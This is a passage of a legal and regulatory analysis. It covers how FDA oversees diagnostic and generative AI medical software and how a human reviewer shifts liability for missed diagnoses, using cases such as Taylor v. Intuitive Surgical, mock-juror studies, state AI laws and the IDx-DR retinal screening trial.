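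FDA had evidence that its review was useful. Over several years, it had placed every 510(k) under one of these product codes on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of the companies had already obtained authorization for similar software, so the holds undermine the idea that experience with one product qualifies a company to skip review of the next. They do not prove that the products were unsafe, since a good program can be tested in a weak study. The company behind the petition had meanwhile submitted its Annalise Enterprise triage software through the ordinary route, and FDA cleared it on March 3, after 95 days.

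FDA's position on software that reads scans fits poorly with the decision support exclusion. The agency doubts that a trained radiologist can spot a bad result even with the scan on the screen, but it lets a nurse or family doctor serve as the safeguard for a program that reads charts. Congress is partly responsible, because it wrote the exclusion. Checking a recommendation against a guideline is also different from judging whether a pattern in an image means cancer, though the difference shrinks when the chart program uses a learned model that its reviewer cannot follow.

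### The August 2026 discussion paper

Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests, fits these categories poorly because one chatbot can explain a disease, suggest a diagnosis and recommend treatment in the same conversation. On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper about such products, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance. The agency says on the paper's web page that the paper proposes no policy change, sets no expectations for evidence, and does not address whether current law would permit its ideas. The public comment period closed on October 19.

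The paper outlines a grid for assessing risk. One axis describes what the software does, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it. At the first and lowest, the software gives information that does not direct the user, such as a risk score for a future heart problem. At the second, it gives information that directs action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care. At the third, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts fully autonomously. Its actions at these last two positions include assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug or starting a set of treatment orders.

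The other axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke the same way. Information can also rank high on this axis. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that FDA's examples of high-risk information include advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care and on how to adjust long-acting insulin.

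FDA judges how directive an output is by its substance. An answer can become more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should." Accounts of FDA's paper differ on what it says about disclaimers. Innolitics reports that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an action-directing output less directive. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) says it "may not," and Crowell & Moring says FDA is still considering the issue. Whichever account is right, telling a patient to talk to her doctor does not remove an app's instruction to double her insulin.

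The same objection could apply to a reminder that a clinician should make the final decision. FDA gives such language more weight in its January guidance. Several of the guidance's examples of single-answer software that FDA does not intend to regulate specify that a professional "reviewed, revised, and finalized" the output or should do so. The two documents also share some reasoning. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA considers whether the user knows enough to evaluate an output, much as it does under the independent-review criterion. FDA suggests that patients may be less able to do this than clinicians, and asks whether generalists pose a similar problem.

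The grid places supervised software below fully autonomous software. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid's two axes to the probability and severity of harm in the international standard for device risk. Supervision lowers the probability of harm only if the supervisor stops some of the errors, so a product's position on the grid should depend on evidence about the supervisor as well as the software.

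The paper's proposed tests could supply some of that evidence. FDA is considering standardized benchmarks followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. According to Innolitics, the benchmarks would examine whether the software's communication encourages automation bias and whether multi-step software stops for human approval before an irreversible step. These tests are useful for evaluating the software, but a supervisor could still approve every request even if the software always stops for approval.

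Testing the software on old patient data, or running it in a clinic without affecting care ("shadow deployment"), shows how accurate it is. Neither test shows how a supervisor responds to the output, because nobody acts on it. A prospective study could record what clinicians do with wrong answers, but FDA says it may not need one for every product. The agency might instead compare the software with a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*.

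FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward, including periodic reviews in which clinicians check real outputs. These reviews could reveal errors that supervisors let through, provided the reviewers also see the final decision. Lenz notes that FDA has endorsed similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them in practice. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies more basic questions that FDA has not answered: which generative functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, and how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III.

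### UpDoc: supervision by setting the rules

The diabetes app UpDoc shows how narrow a supervised function can be. FDA (2025) cleared it through 510(k) on December 23, 2025 (K253281), for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician first enters a plan with the type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, glucose targets and rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by speaking or typing to an automated agent. The software calculates the next dose from that plan and gives the patient the instruction.

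The clinician supervises mainly by choosing the rules in advance and monitoring the patient's data, and does not have to approve each dose. As further safeguards, the app limits how much a dose can change at once, and it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if she reports a symptom that the plan does not cover.

FDA's evidence requirements reflected this design. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "not applicable." The company relied on similarity to d-Nav, an earlier insulin-dosing system, along with software documentation and usability studies with patients and clinicians. FDA also authorized a change control plan that lets the company add languages, insulin products and some dosing features. Every change must keep the dose calculation deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

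Digital Health Insights reports that a trial published in 2023 found the underlying technology helped patients reach their optimal insulin dose faster than standard care, but FDA's summary does not rely on that trial. The discussion paper treats insulin adjustment as high-risk, so clearance without a clinical study makes sense only because fixed rules determine the dose. The clearance is weaker support for software that would choose the dose itself. Innolitics notes that FDA's record covers a narrower product than the clinical AI platform UpDoc described at launch.

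It is unclear whether UpDoc counts as generative AI. The law firm McGuireWoods describes it as software that uses patient-facing large language models, the technology behind chatbots. But in September 2026 a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI device. The most likely explanation is that officials classify UpDoc by its dose calculator rather than its conversational software. The conversation still matters for patients, because a correct formula gives the wrong dose if the agent records the wrong glucose reading.

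### How FDA tests the reviewer

FDA's most direct evidence about human review comes from reader studies, a common way to test detection and diagnosis aids. Clinicians interpret a set of cases with and without the software, and the developer compares both sets of answers with the patients' true conditions. This tests clinicians and software together, which is more informative than a statement on the label that a doctor will check the output.

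But a successful reader study does not show that readers catch the software's errors. Suppose a program marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses 10. Working alone, readers find 80 cancers, including 8 of the 10 that the program misses. With the program, they find 86 of the marked cancers but only 4 of the others, because they search unmarked areas less carefully. Their total rises from 80 to 90, so the study succeeds even though they catch half as many of the cancers the program misses. A developer could report this breakdown from the same data, but the regulations require overall reader performance. Researchers have therefore run separate experiments on how clinicians respond to wrong answers from software.

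In human-factors tests, the developer watches representative users perform critical tasks and looks for mistakes that could cause harm. FDA concluded from such tests that patients and clinicians could operate UpDoc safely. That is good evidence that a doctor can enter an insulin plan correctly. Unless the developer included a dangerous plan or instruction in the tests, however, they do not show that the doctor can recognize one, and FDA's public summary does not mention any such exercise.

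Developers of triage software must show that urgent cases reach a reader effectively, but they largely do not have to show that the reader then interprets those cases well. Developers of excluded decision support software face even fewer requirements. The chart program's developer submits nothing to FDA and may never run a usability test. Federal injury-reporting rules apply only to devices, so they do not require the developer to tell FDA if doctors routinely accept the program's advice without looking at the lab results behind it and a patient is harmed.

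## How does a human reviewer shift liability?

FDA considers what a human reviewer adds to a program before it is sold. If a patient is later injured, the patient can sue the reviewer, and the developer can blame the reviewer for the injury. Two versions of the retinal case show how much a reviewer affects liability.

In the first version, the clinic sends the patient's photographs to a remote eye specialist, along with the program's finding of no disease. The specialist opens the file, clicks "approve" and goes on to the next patient. In the second version, the clinic relies on the program's finding without involving a specialist. In both versions, the disease was visible in the photographs, the program missed it, and the patient lost much of her sight. The program has ordinary 510(k) clearance, so preemption does not block her claims against the developer.

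### With a specialist's approval

The patient's strongest claim is for malpractice against the specialist. The standard of care often depends on what doctors in the field customarily do, according to *Physician and Device Manufacturer Tort Liability for Remote Patient Monitoring Devices* (2024). Another eye specialist can study the stored photographs and testify that a competent colleague would have seen the damage, so the patient does not have to explain how the neural network went wrong. Lawyers also have long experience with this kind of claim. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that 71.3% of malpractice claims in radiology involve diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in radiology cases averaged $344,197 from 2010 to 2025.

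The *Sampson* litigation over heart-screening software followed this pattern. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to the clinic in 2015, months after his father had died at 56 of a congenital heart defect, according to Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*. Mello and Guha explain that the claim against his physicians argued that they should have questioned the software's report or reached the right answer themselves. The developer defeated the negligence claim in part because its license left the final decision to the physicians and in part because it was not a "healthcare provider" under state law. Any developer whose license gives a human reviewer the final decision can try the same argument.

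The specialist also helps the developer defend itself against claims that it failed to warn patients. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, warning the specialist can be enough, because courts assume that a doctor will learn about the product, apply that knowledge to the particular patient and decide what the patient needs to know. If the developer told the specialist that the program often misses small hemorrhages, it has probably met its duty to warn, even if nobody told the patient.

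Even if the warning was inadequate, the patient must prove that a better one would have changed what the specialist did. Some states presume that a doctor would have followed an adequate warning, but the developer can offer evidence against this, such as records showing that the specialist approved hundreds of results without ever opening the manual. A reviewer's carelessness can therefore make it harder for the patient to hold the developer liable for a poor warning.

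The doctrine does not protect a developer from manufacturing defect claims, and it protects against design defect claims only indirectly. In some states, a maker that gives adequate warnings is immune from strict liability for the design of a product that cannot be made completely safe. Courts disagree about whether all prescription devices count as such products.

### Causation and shared fault

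To win a design claim, the patient must also prove that the program's flaw caused her injury. She can argue that a correct result would have led to a referral. The developer will answer that the specialist had the photographs and a duty to read them. It may also argue that the specialist's carelessness was a superseding cause, an intervening event that frees an earlier wrongdoer from liability.

This defense generally fails if the carelessness was reasonably foreseeable. A developer can easily foresee that some reviewers will trust a program too much, and FDA describes that tendency in its guidance on decision support software. But juries often decide what was foreseeable, so the developer may still get to present its case against the specialist at trial.

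*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), a Washington Supreme Court opinion by Justice Owens, shows how a manufacturer can use a doctor's mistakes in its defense. In 2008 a surgeon used Intuitive's da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. It was the surgeon's first such operation without a supervisor. Intuitive had advised surgeons to start with simple cases and choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such surgeries. The operation tore his rectal wall. He suffered lasting injuries and died about four years later.

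Before trial, the surgeon, a partner, their practice and the hospital all settled, leaving Intuitive as the only defendant. An expert witness for Intuitive told the jury that the surgeon was negligent. The jurors ruled for the company because they found its warnings to the surgeon adequate, so they did not have to decide whether the surgeon's conduct was a superseding cause. The Washington Supreme Court later ordered a new trial on other grounds, but said the judge was right to let the jury consider that defense.

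More often, the developer will use the specialist's mistake to reduce its share of the damages. Suppose a jury sets the patient's damages at $1 million and assigns 70% of the fault to the specialist, 20% to the developer and 10% to the clinic. What the developer pays depends on the state's rule for dividing damages:

- Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the developer pays $200,000. If the specialist has only $500,000 in insurance and other assets, the patient goes without the remaining $200,000 of the specialist's share.
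- Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from the developer, which must then try to recover the excess from the others.
- Some states impose joint liability only on a defendant with most of the fault, often at least 51%. In those states the developer again pays $200,000.

Most states reduce a patient's award by her own share of the fault, so if a jury finds her 10% at fault for skipping a follow-up appointment, she loses 10% of the award. A few states still follow contributory negligence, under which any fault on her part can bar her from recovering anything.

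### Without a specialist

The patient no longer has an easy malpractice claim. She can sue the primary care doctor who ordered the test, but the doctor can argue that family physicians ordinarily rely on tests they cannot interpret themselves. That defense is weaker if she had complained of blurred vision and the doctor relied on the result alone.

The clinic is also liable for its own mistakes, such as taking poor photographs or missing a software update. Mello and Guha cite *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients accused a hospital of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software managed administrative functions, the patients could sue for ordinary negligence rather than malpractice.

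Without a specialist reviewer, the developer becomes the main target and loses its best argument about causation, which is that a specialist had a chance to correct the error. The jury that assigned 70% of the fault to the specialist would have to divide that share among the remaining parties.

It is less clear whether the learned intermediary doctrine still applies. FDA's retinal regulation covers prescription software, so the developer can argue that the ordering doctor is the intermediary. That doctor can pass on a general warning that the test misses some disease and recommend a full eye examination, but usually can't tell whether the program misread a particular photograph.

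The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a summary of the law that many courts consult, offers the patient some help. It says a maker must warn patients directly when it has reason to know that health care providers will not be in a position to reduce the risk. The standard example is a mass vaccination program in which no doctor assesses patients individually. An autonomous test at a pharmacy would resemble that example closely, more than a test that a doctor orders and then discusses with the patient would.

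Even so, the patient may find it harder to recover money in this version, because she will probably have to identify a specific flaw in the program to support her claims against the developer. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* mentions another possibility, treating the AI as the clinic's subordinate, so that the clinic pays for its errors as it would for an employee's. The patient would then not have to prove a defect, but employers are normally liable for the wrongdoing of people, and the law does not treat a program as a person who can be negligent.

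### Designing for an inattentive reviewer

A developer cannot always defeat a design claim by telling reviewers to be careful. Under section 2 of the Restatement, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product should do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The Restatement's rationale is that users may be inattentive or may lack the motivation to follow instructions.

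The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A tire exploded when a mechanic ignored a prominent warning label and tried to mount it on a wheel of the wrong size. The court upheld the finding of a design defect because a safer design was available.

In the first version of the retinal case, the patient's lawyer could argue that the approval screen was defectively designed. Perhaps it showed the program's result before the specialist looked at the photographs and let the specialist approve the whole case with one click. A safer design might hide the result until the specialist had recorded an independent opinion, then prompt the specialist to explain any disagreement. The lawyer would need evidence that this alternative catches more disease at a reasonable cost.

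Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested something similar. They randomly assigned licensed physicians to four groups and analyzed results from 96 of them, 24 in each group. Every physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, saw advice from ChatGPT and could then revise the diagnosis. The groups differed in what the system told them about responsibility:

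| Group | Final diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI developer equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference, which is a problem for any developer whose main safeguard is a sentence in the license. The reminders improved accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group. However, the published results don't separate the cases in which ChatGPT was wrong, so the reminders may have helped physicians catch its errors or persuaded them to accept its correct advice. A reminder that appears only after a disagreement also would not help the retinal patient if the specialist made the same mistake as the program.

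Developers have a strong counterargument in some courts. Under the Restatement's separate rule for prescription drugs and devices, a design is defective only if reasonable health care providers who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it for any class of patients. A retinal program that helps most patients would easily pass this test, however poor its approval screen. Few courts have adopted the rule, so the outcome depends heavily on the state.

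### Warning the hospital as well as the doctor

*Taylor* needed a new trial because the trial judge had refused to tell jurors that Intuitive may have owed a warning to the hospital that bought the robot. The judge's reason was that Intuitive had warned the surgeon. Owens held that the refusal was wrong because Washington's product liability statute requires adequate warnings "with the product," and the hospital was the buyer.

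Owens also held that the learned intermediary doctrine did not apply. A doctor is an intermediary between the manufacturer and the patient, but has no duty to pass warnings on to the hospital. The hospital needed the information because it decided which surgeons could use the robot. It had let Taylor's surgeon operate alone after two supervised procedures, although experts testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 procedures to become confident with the machine. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft manual as much as its pilots do.

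Yeary, writing for defense lawyers, called the decision bizarre and objected that the court cited no precedent for a separate duty to hospitals. The objection about precedent is fair, and the ruling binds only courts applying Washington law. But the court's practical reasoning is persuasive and applies well to diagnostic software. A specialist can control how carefully they examine a photograph, but the clinic usually decides how many cases they must review in an hour and whether anyone checks their work.

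Mello and Guha advise hospitals to judge each AI tool partly by how likely people are to catch its errors, which depends on how much time they have and how much of the tool's reasoning they can see. A clinic needs information from the developer to make that judgment. If a developer knew that reviewers missed more errors when they worked quickly but told only the reviewers, it might be liable under *Taylor* for failing to tell the clinic.

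### Is diagnostic software a product?

Courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product, and strict liability applies only to products. If a court regards a diagnostic program as a service or as information, the patient generally has to prove that the developer was negligent.

In a chapter of *AI and Data as Medical Devices* (Cohen, Minssen and colleagues, 2022), Barbara Evans and Frank Pasquale argue that FDA has largely settled whether the software it regulates is a product or a service. Congress gave FDA power over products such as drugs and devices and left medical services to the states, so when FDA regulates a program as a device, it is treating the program as a product. A state court that disagreed would imply that FDA had exceeded its authority, and they think few courts would want to do that.

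The argument helps patients but is not conclusive. A state court can accept that a program is a device under federal law and still decide that "product" means something narrower in its own tort law. Evans and Pasquale also expected courts to defer heavily to FDA's technical decisions. But they wrote before *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes, and whether software is a device depends partly on what the statute means.

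Their reasoning gives developers another reason to seek the decision support exclusion, because a program that avoids FDA regulation is easier to describe as a service. Evans and Pasquale suggest how a patient could respond if a developer avoided regulation by saying that doctors could review the basis for the program's advice. The patient could call her doctor as a witness and ask how the program reached its recommendation. If the doctor could not explain this, the program would have departed from its intended design, which is the definition of a manufacturing defect.

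This claim would be powerful if courts accepted it, because the patient would not have to prove carelessness or a safer alternative. But a program that no doctor can follow is usually opaque in every copy, so a judge may well treat the opacity as a design problem. The patient would also have to show that a doctor who understood the recommendation would have rejected it.

Some recent rulings on consumer software favor plaintiffs. In 2023 a federal judge in California hearing lawsuits over social media addiction examined the apps feature by feature and let product liability claims proceed over features such as parental controls. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot app was a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression in its conversations. These were early rulings by trial courts,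 and neither case involved medicine. But Mello and Guha found that courts tend not to distinguish AI from other software, so decisions about consumer apps could influence medical cases.

The Florida distinction suggests that the retinal patient should challenge how the program works rather than its statement that she has no disease. The statement looks like information, which courts are reluctant to call defective. The threshold that produced it is part of how the program works, and so is the choice of training photographs, which Evans and Pasquale treat as a design decision. She would still have to show that a better set of training data was reasonably available.

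### Who pays under the contract

Contracts can change who finally bears the loss. An indemnity clause requires one company to reimburse another for certain claims. If the clinic has agreed to indemnify the developer and the developer owes the patient $200,000, the clinic must repay the developer. The patient never signed this contract, so it does not limit her right to sue the developer. But the developer can recover only what the clinic is able to pay, and malpractice insurance often excludes liability that a clinic has assumed by contract.

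A license may also include a disclaimer stating that the program only supports clinical judgment and that a professional makes every final decision. The developer can use this language, as in *Sampson*, to argue that it never owed the patient a duty. A disclaimer can therefore protect the developer more than an indemnity can, but only if there is a professional to name.

Evans and Pasquale report that developers commonly shift liability to health care providers through license terms. Contracts for electronic health records may also include gag clauses that stop providers from disclosing safety problems. A clinic that discovers a pattern of missed disease could then have the best evidence against the developer but be unable to share it with other clinics.

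Mello and Guha advised hospitals in 2024 to bargain for better terms, because many developers were competing for their business. They recommended that developers pay for errors in a model's output and that hospitals pay for misuse or poor deployment. But in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, expects software companies to have more bargaining power and to become better at protecting themselves from liability. Both views may be right for different buyers, since a large hospital system can negotiate terms while a small clinic has to accept what it is offered. Some makers of autonomous products have agreed to accept liability for their products' errors.

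A human reviewer makes Mello and Guha's division harder to apply. When a specialist approves a wrong result, the developer can call it poor supervision and the clinic can call it a model error. Unless the contract specifies which description prevails, the developer and the clinic may end up in a second lawsuit over who pays for the first.

### How mock jurors judge reviewers

Very few juries have decided cases about medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases. The best-known study of radiologists is by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025). According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in one patient's brain and an abnormality in another's chest. Some participants were told that no AI was involved,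 while others were told what the AI had found and, in some groups, how often it was wrong.

The same team later ran a smaller experiment with 282 people, described in the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* and published in *Nature Health* in 2026. The AI always detected the brain bleed and the radiologist always rejected its finding. The experiment varied whether the radiologist had also read the scan once before seeing the AI's result. The table gives the results for the brain bleed in both experiments.

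| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| **Second experiment (AI found the bleed)** | |
| Radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result | 75% |
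| Radiologist read it without the AI, then again with it | 53% |

The specialist in the retinal case is in the same position as the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed. Participants judged that radiologist slightly less harshly than one who had worked alone, and much less harshly once they knew the AI's error rate. FDA requires the label of retinal software to summarize its test results, so the specialist's lawyer would have such figures available.

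Participants were hardest on radiologists who overruled a correct AI. These results give a reviewer who mainly wants to avoid being sued good reason to accept the program's positive findings, but much less reason to search for disease after the program reports none, even though that search would have saved the retinal patient's sight.

The second experiment suggests that an independent first reading could protect radiologists who disagree with the AI, but AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality. Reading each scan twice also takes time. The experiment tested how jurors reacted to two readings, not whether they find more disease than one.

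Research on treatment decisions points in a similar direction. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation and harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults. The patient had ovarian cancer, and the AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the physician's decision was.

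When the AI recommended the standard dose, physicians who accepted it were rated 5.45 for reasonableness on average, and those who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, the averages were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, which the researchers treated as equivalent. Legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would punish doctors for following unusual AI advice, but these ratings give that fear little support. German physicians, whose colleagues advise courts as experts, also rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. The differences are modest, and these results are ratings rather than verdicts.

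In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people blame the AI itself. They gave 199 American participants two of four invented cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a weight-loss plan and a leaked manuscript. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. After learning that an AI cannot legally be at fault, participants had to divide the fault again without it.

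In the first round, 36% of participants put some of the blame on the AI. In the second, some of that blame often moved to the user or the victim instead of the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the relevant responses, depending on how the researchers measured it, a range too wide for a precise estimate. They had also written the cases so that victims and users plausibly shared the fault. Even so, the result suggests a risk for the retinal patient in the version without a specialist, because jurors who blame the program may not transfer all of that blame to its developer.

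These participants all read short summaries alone, while real jurors hear competing experts and deliberate together. So the experiments are better evidence about which facts make jurors harsher or more lenient than about how often patients would win.

### State laws on AI liability and professional decisions

No federal statute divides liability for medical AI, so changes have come from the states. California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They keep their other defenses, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

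In the version of the retinal case without a specialist, AB 316 would stop the developer and the clinic from blaming the program's independent behavior, but the patient would still have to prove negligence or a defect. In the version with a specialist, the statute would still let the developer tell the jury that the specialist should have caught the error.

Other state laws reserve certain decisions for licensed professionals. Illinois restricts the use of AI in therapy without a licensed professional, according to AJMC. Since 2025, California has required health insurers to have a physician or another qualified professional make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. A Texas law in force since September 2025 lets health care practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they follow state medical board standards in reviewing the records it creates. They must also tell patients that they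 are using AI.

In a lawsuit, a patient could cite the Texas law as evidence that a doctor who approved a result without looking at it fell below the standard of care. The developer could cite the same law to explain why it expected a careful review.

Colorado's 2026 law replacing its earlier AI Act divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when an automated system materially influences an important decision, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it. But the provision covers only claims under the state's antidiscrimination law. The retinal patient could use it if she alleged that the program discriminated, for example by missing disease more often in patients of her race, but not for an ordinary missed diagnosis.

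## What happened when AI diagnostics were sold without a reviewer?

A few companies have sold diagnostic AI with no specialist to check its results. The program in the retinal case closely resembles one of these products, IDx-DR, which FDA authorized through De Novo in April 2018. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI FDA authorized in any field of medicine. Its maker, IDx, later renamed itself Digital Diagnostics and now sells the program as LumineticsCore.

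### The IDx-DR trial

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the program at ten primary care sites on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease. Michael Abràmoff founded IDx, but the company locked the software before the trial began, so nobody could adjust it to fit the results.

Existing clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. The program checked them for "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy, the point at which American eye doctors recommend a specialist's evaluation. For comparison, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, along with scans showing the retina in cross-section. A reading center in Wisconsin graded these images, which contained more information than the photographs given to the program. The table shows the results for the 819 people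 with both a usable program result and a complete reference grade.

| Program's result | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |

After a statistical adjustment for the way the trial recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the program correctly cleared, was 90.7%. Both estimates exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that IDx had discussed with FDA beforehand. But the margin of error for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. Forty more people had no complete reference grade. If the program was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity was 80.7%.

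Of the 581 people the program cleared, 25 had the disease, or about one in 23. Most of these missed cases were not yet urgent. The program caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed vision-threatening disease, and 47 of 51 when the researchers also counted disease visible on the cross-sectional scans. A patient with a milder missed case could still be diagnosed at her next annual screening, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams.

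An almost identical version of the program had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test, so a developer relying only on that result would have badly underestimated the program's errors. Specialists also miss disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. Those studies involved different patients, so they do not prove that the program is better than a specialist.

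Results outside the trial depend heavily on how graders define disease. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which three retinal specialists graded patients' photographs under two sets of criteria. The program's sensitivity for disease that needed a referral was 91% under one and 68% under the other. In a lawsuit, each side would have reason to choose the criteria that favored its case.

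### What the label leaves out

FDA authorized IDx-DR only for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have never been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy. Fornadel and Moran (2020), two lawyers who defend device makers, add that the label specifies one model of retinal camera for use with the program.

This narrow use did not include detecting other eye diseases. In the trial, the program did not flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with deposits or tissue loss that can indicate macular degeneration. A patient who hears that her test was negative may still think that her eyes are healthy. If she later lost sight to glaucoma, the developer could respond that the program was not labeled for detecting it.

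The program also checks whether photographs are good enough to analyze and prompts the operator to retake them if they aren't. In the trial, it could not give a result for 33 of 852 people, or about 4%. Ten of those 33 had the disease, so a clinic that sent such patients home without a referral would miss many cases.

### IDx's promise to accept liability

A family doctor has little reason to buy a test if she will be liable for errors she cannot see. IDx dealt with this by accepting liability itself. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abràmoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous AI as a system that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator "assumes medical liability." Fornadel and Moran report that IDx bought insurance to cover patient injuries, but they do not name the insurer or give the policy's limits. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*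 says the manufacturer accepts liability by contract and calls the arrangement "innovative but exceptional."

The promise most plausibly covers a wrong result when a clinic has used the program as its label directs. The company probably did not also agree to pay when a clinic tested a patient outside the label or ignored a positive result. Poor photographs are a harder case, because a developer would normally blame the clinic for them, but here the program's own quality check would have accepted them.

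A contract between IDx and a clinic protects the clinic first. The patient gains a defendant with insurance, but she still has to prove that the company is legally responsible unless it concedes fault. Unless "medical liability" means that a court would judge the company as it would a doctor, she would still have to find the flaw in the program.

Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who reviewed software injury cases with Guha, discussed a similar question in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She said courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI bears the responsibility a doctor would, mostly because "they have not been asked to yet." She also saw little evidence that such claims were coming. The apparent lack of claims is weak evidence that retinal AI is safe, because patients may never suspect a missed diagnosis.

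### EyeArt, AEYE-DS and payment

Once FDA had created a device type for IDx-DR, competitors could use the 510(k) route. Eyenuk's EyeArt gained clearance in 2020, and AEYE Health's AEYE-DS followed in 2022. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*, a review for health care providers, reports a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% for EyeArt. By these figures, EyeArt misses less disease than IDx-DR and refers slightly more healthy people, but the comparison isn't fair because the two trials tested different patients.

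Since 2021, American clinics have had a billing code, 92229, for retinal images that software analyzes automatically at the point of care. Neighboring codes cover images that a physician or other staff review remotely. The separate code lets a clinic charge for the autonomous test without paying a specialist to interpret it. Medicare began paying a national rate of roughly $45 in 2022. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, which Abràmoff co-wrote with Saenz, Harned and colleagues, says that both Medicare and commercial insurers are adapting their payment models to autonomous AI.

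Uptake has been modest. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics for IDx-DR, but that does not show how often each clinic uses it. Researchers who searched a large set of American insurance claims through mid-2023 found only about 15,000 for AI diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, although some 38 million Americans have diabetes. The small number of tests is another reason not to conclude much from the shortage of lawsuits.

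### Why radiology went differently

Most of the AI products on FDA's list are for radiology, but as of early December 2026 FDA does not appear to have authorized any of those to report a diagnosis without a radiologist. In *Who Is Responsible (and Liable) for AI Use in Healthcare?*, Dixe de Oliveira Santo and Cook (2022) wrote that responsibility therefore stayed with the radiologist. They expected developers to bear more of the risk if FDA ever cleared autonomous products.

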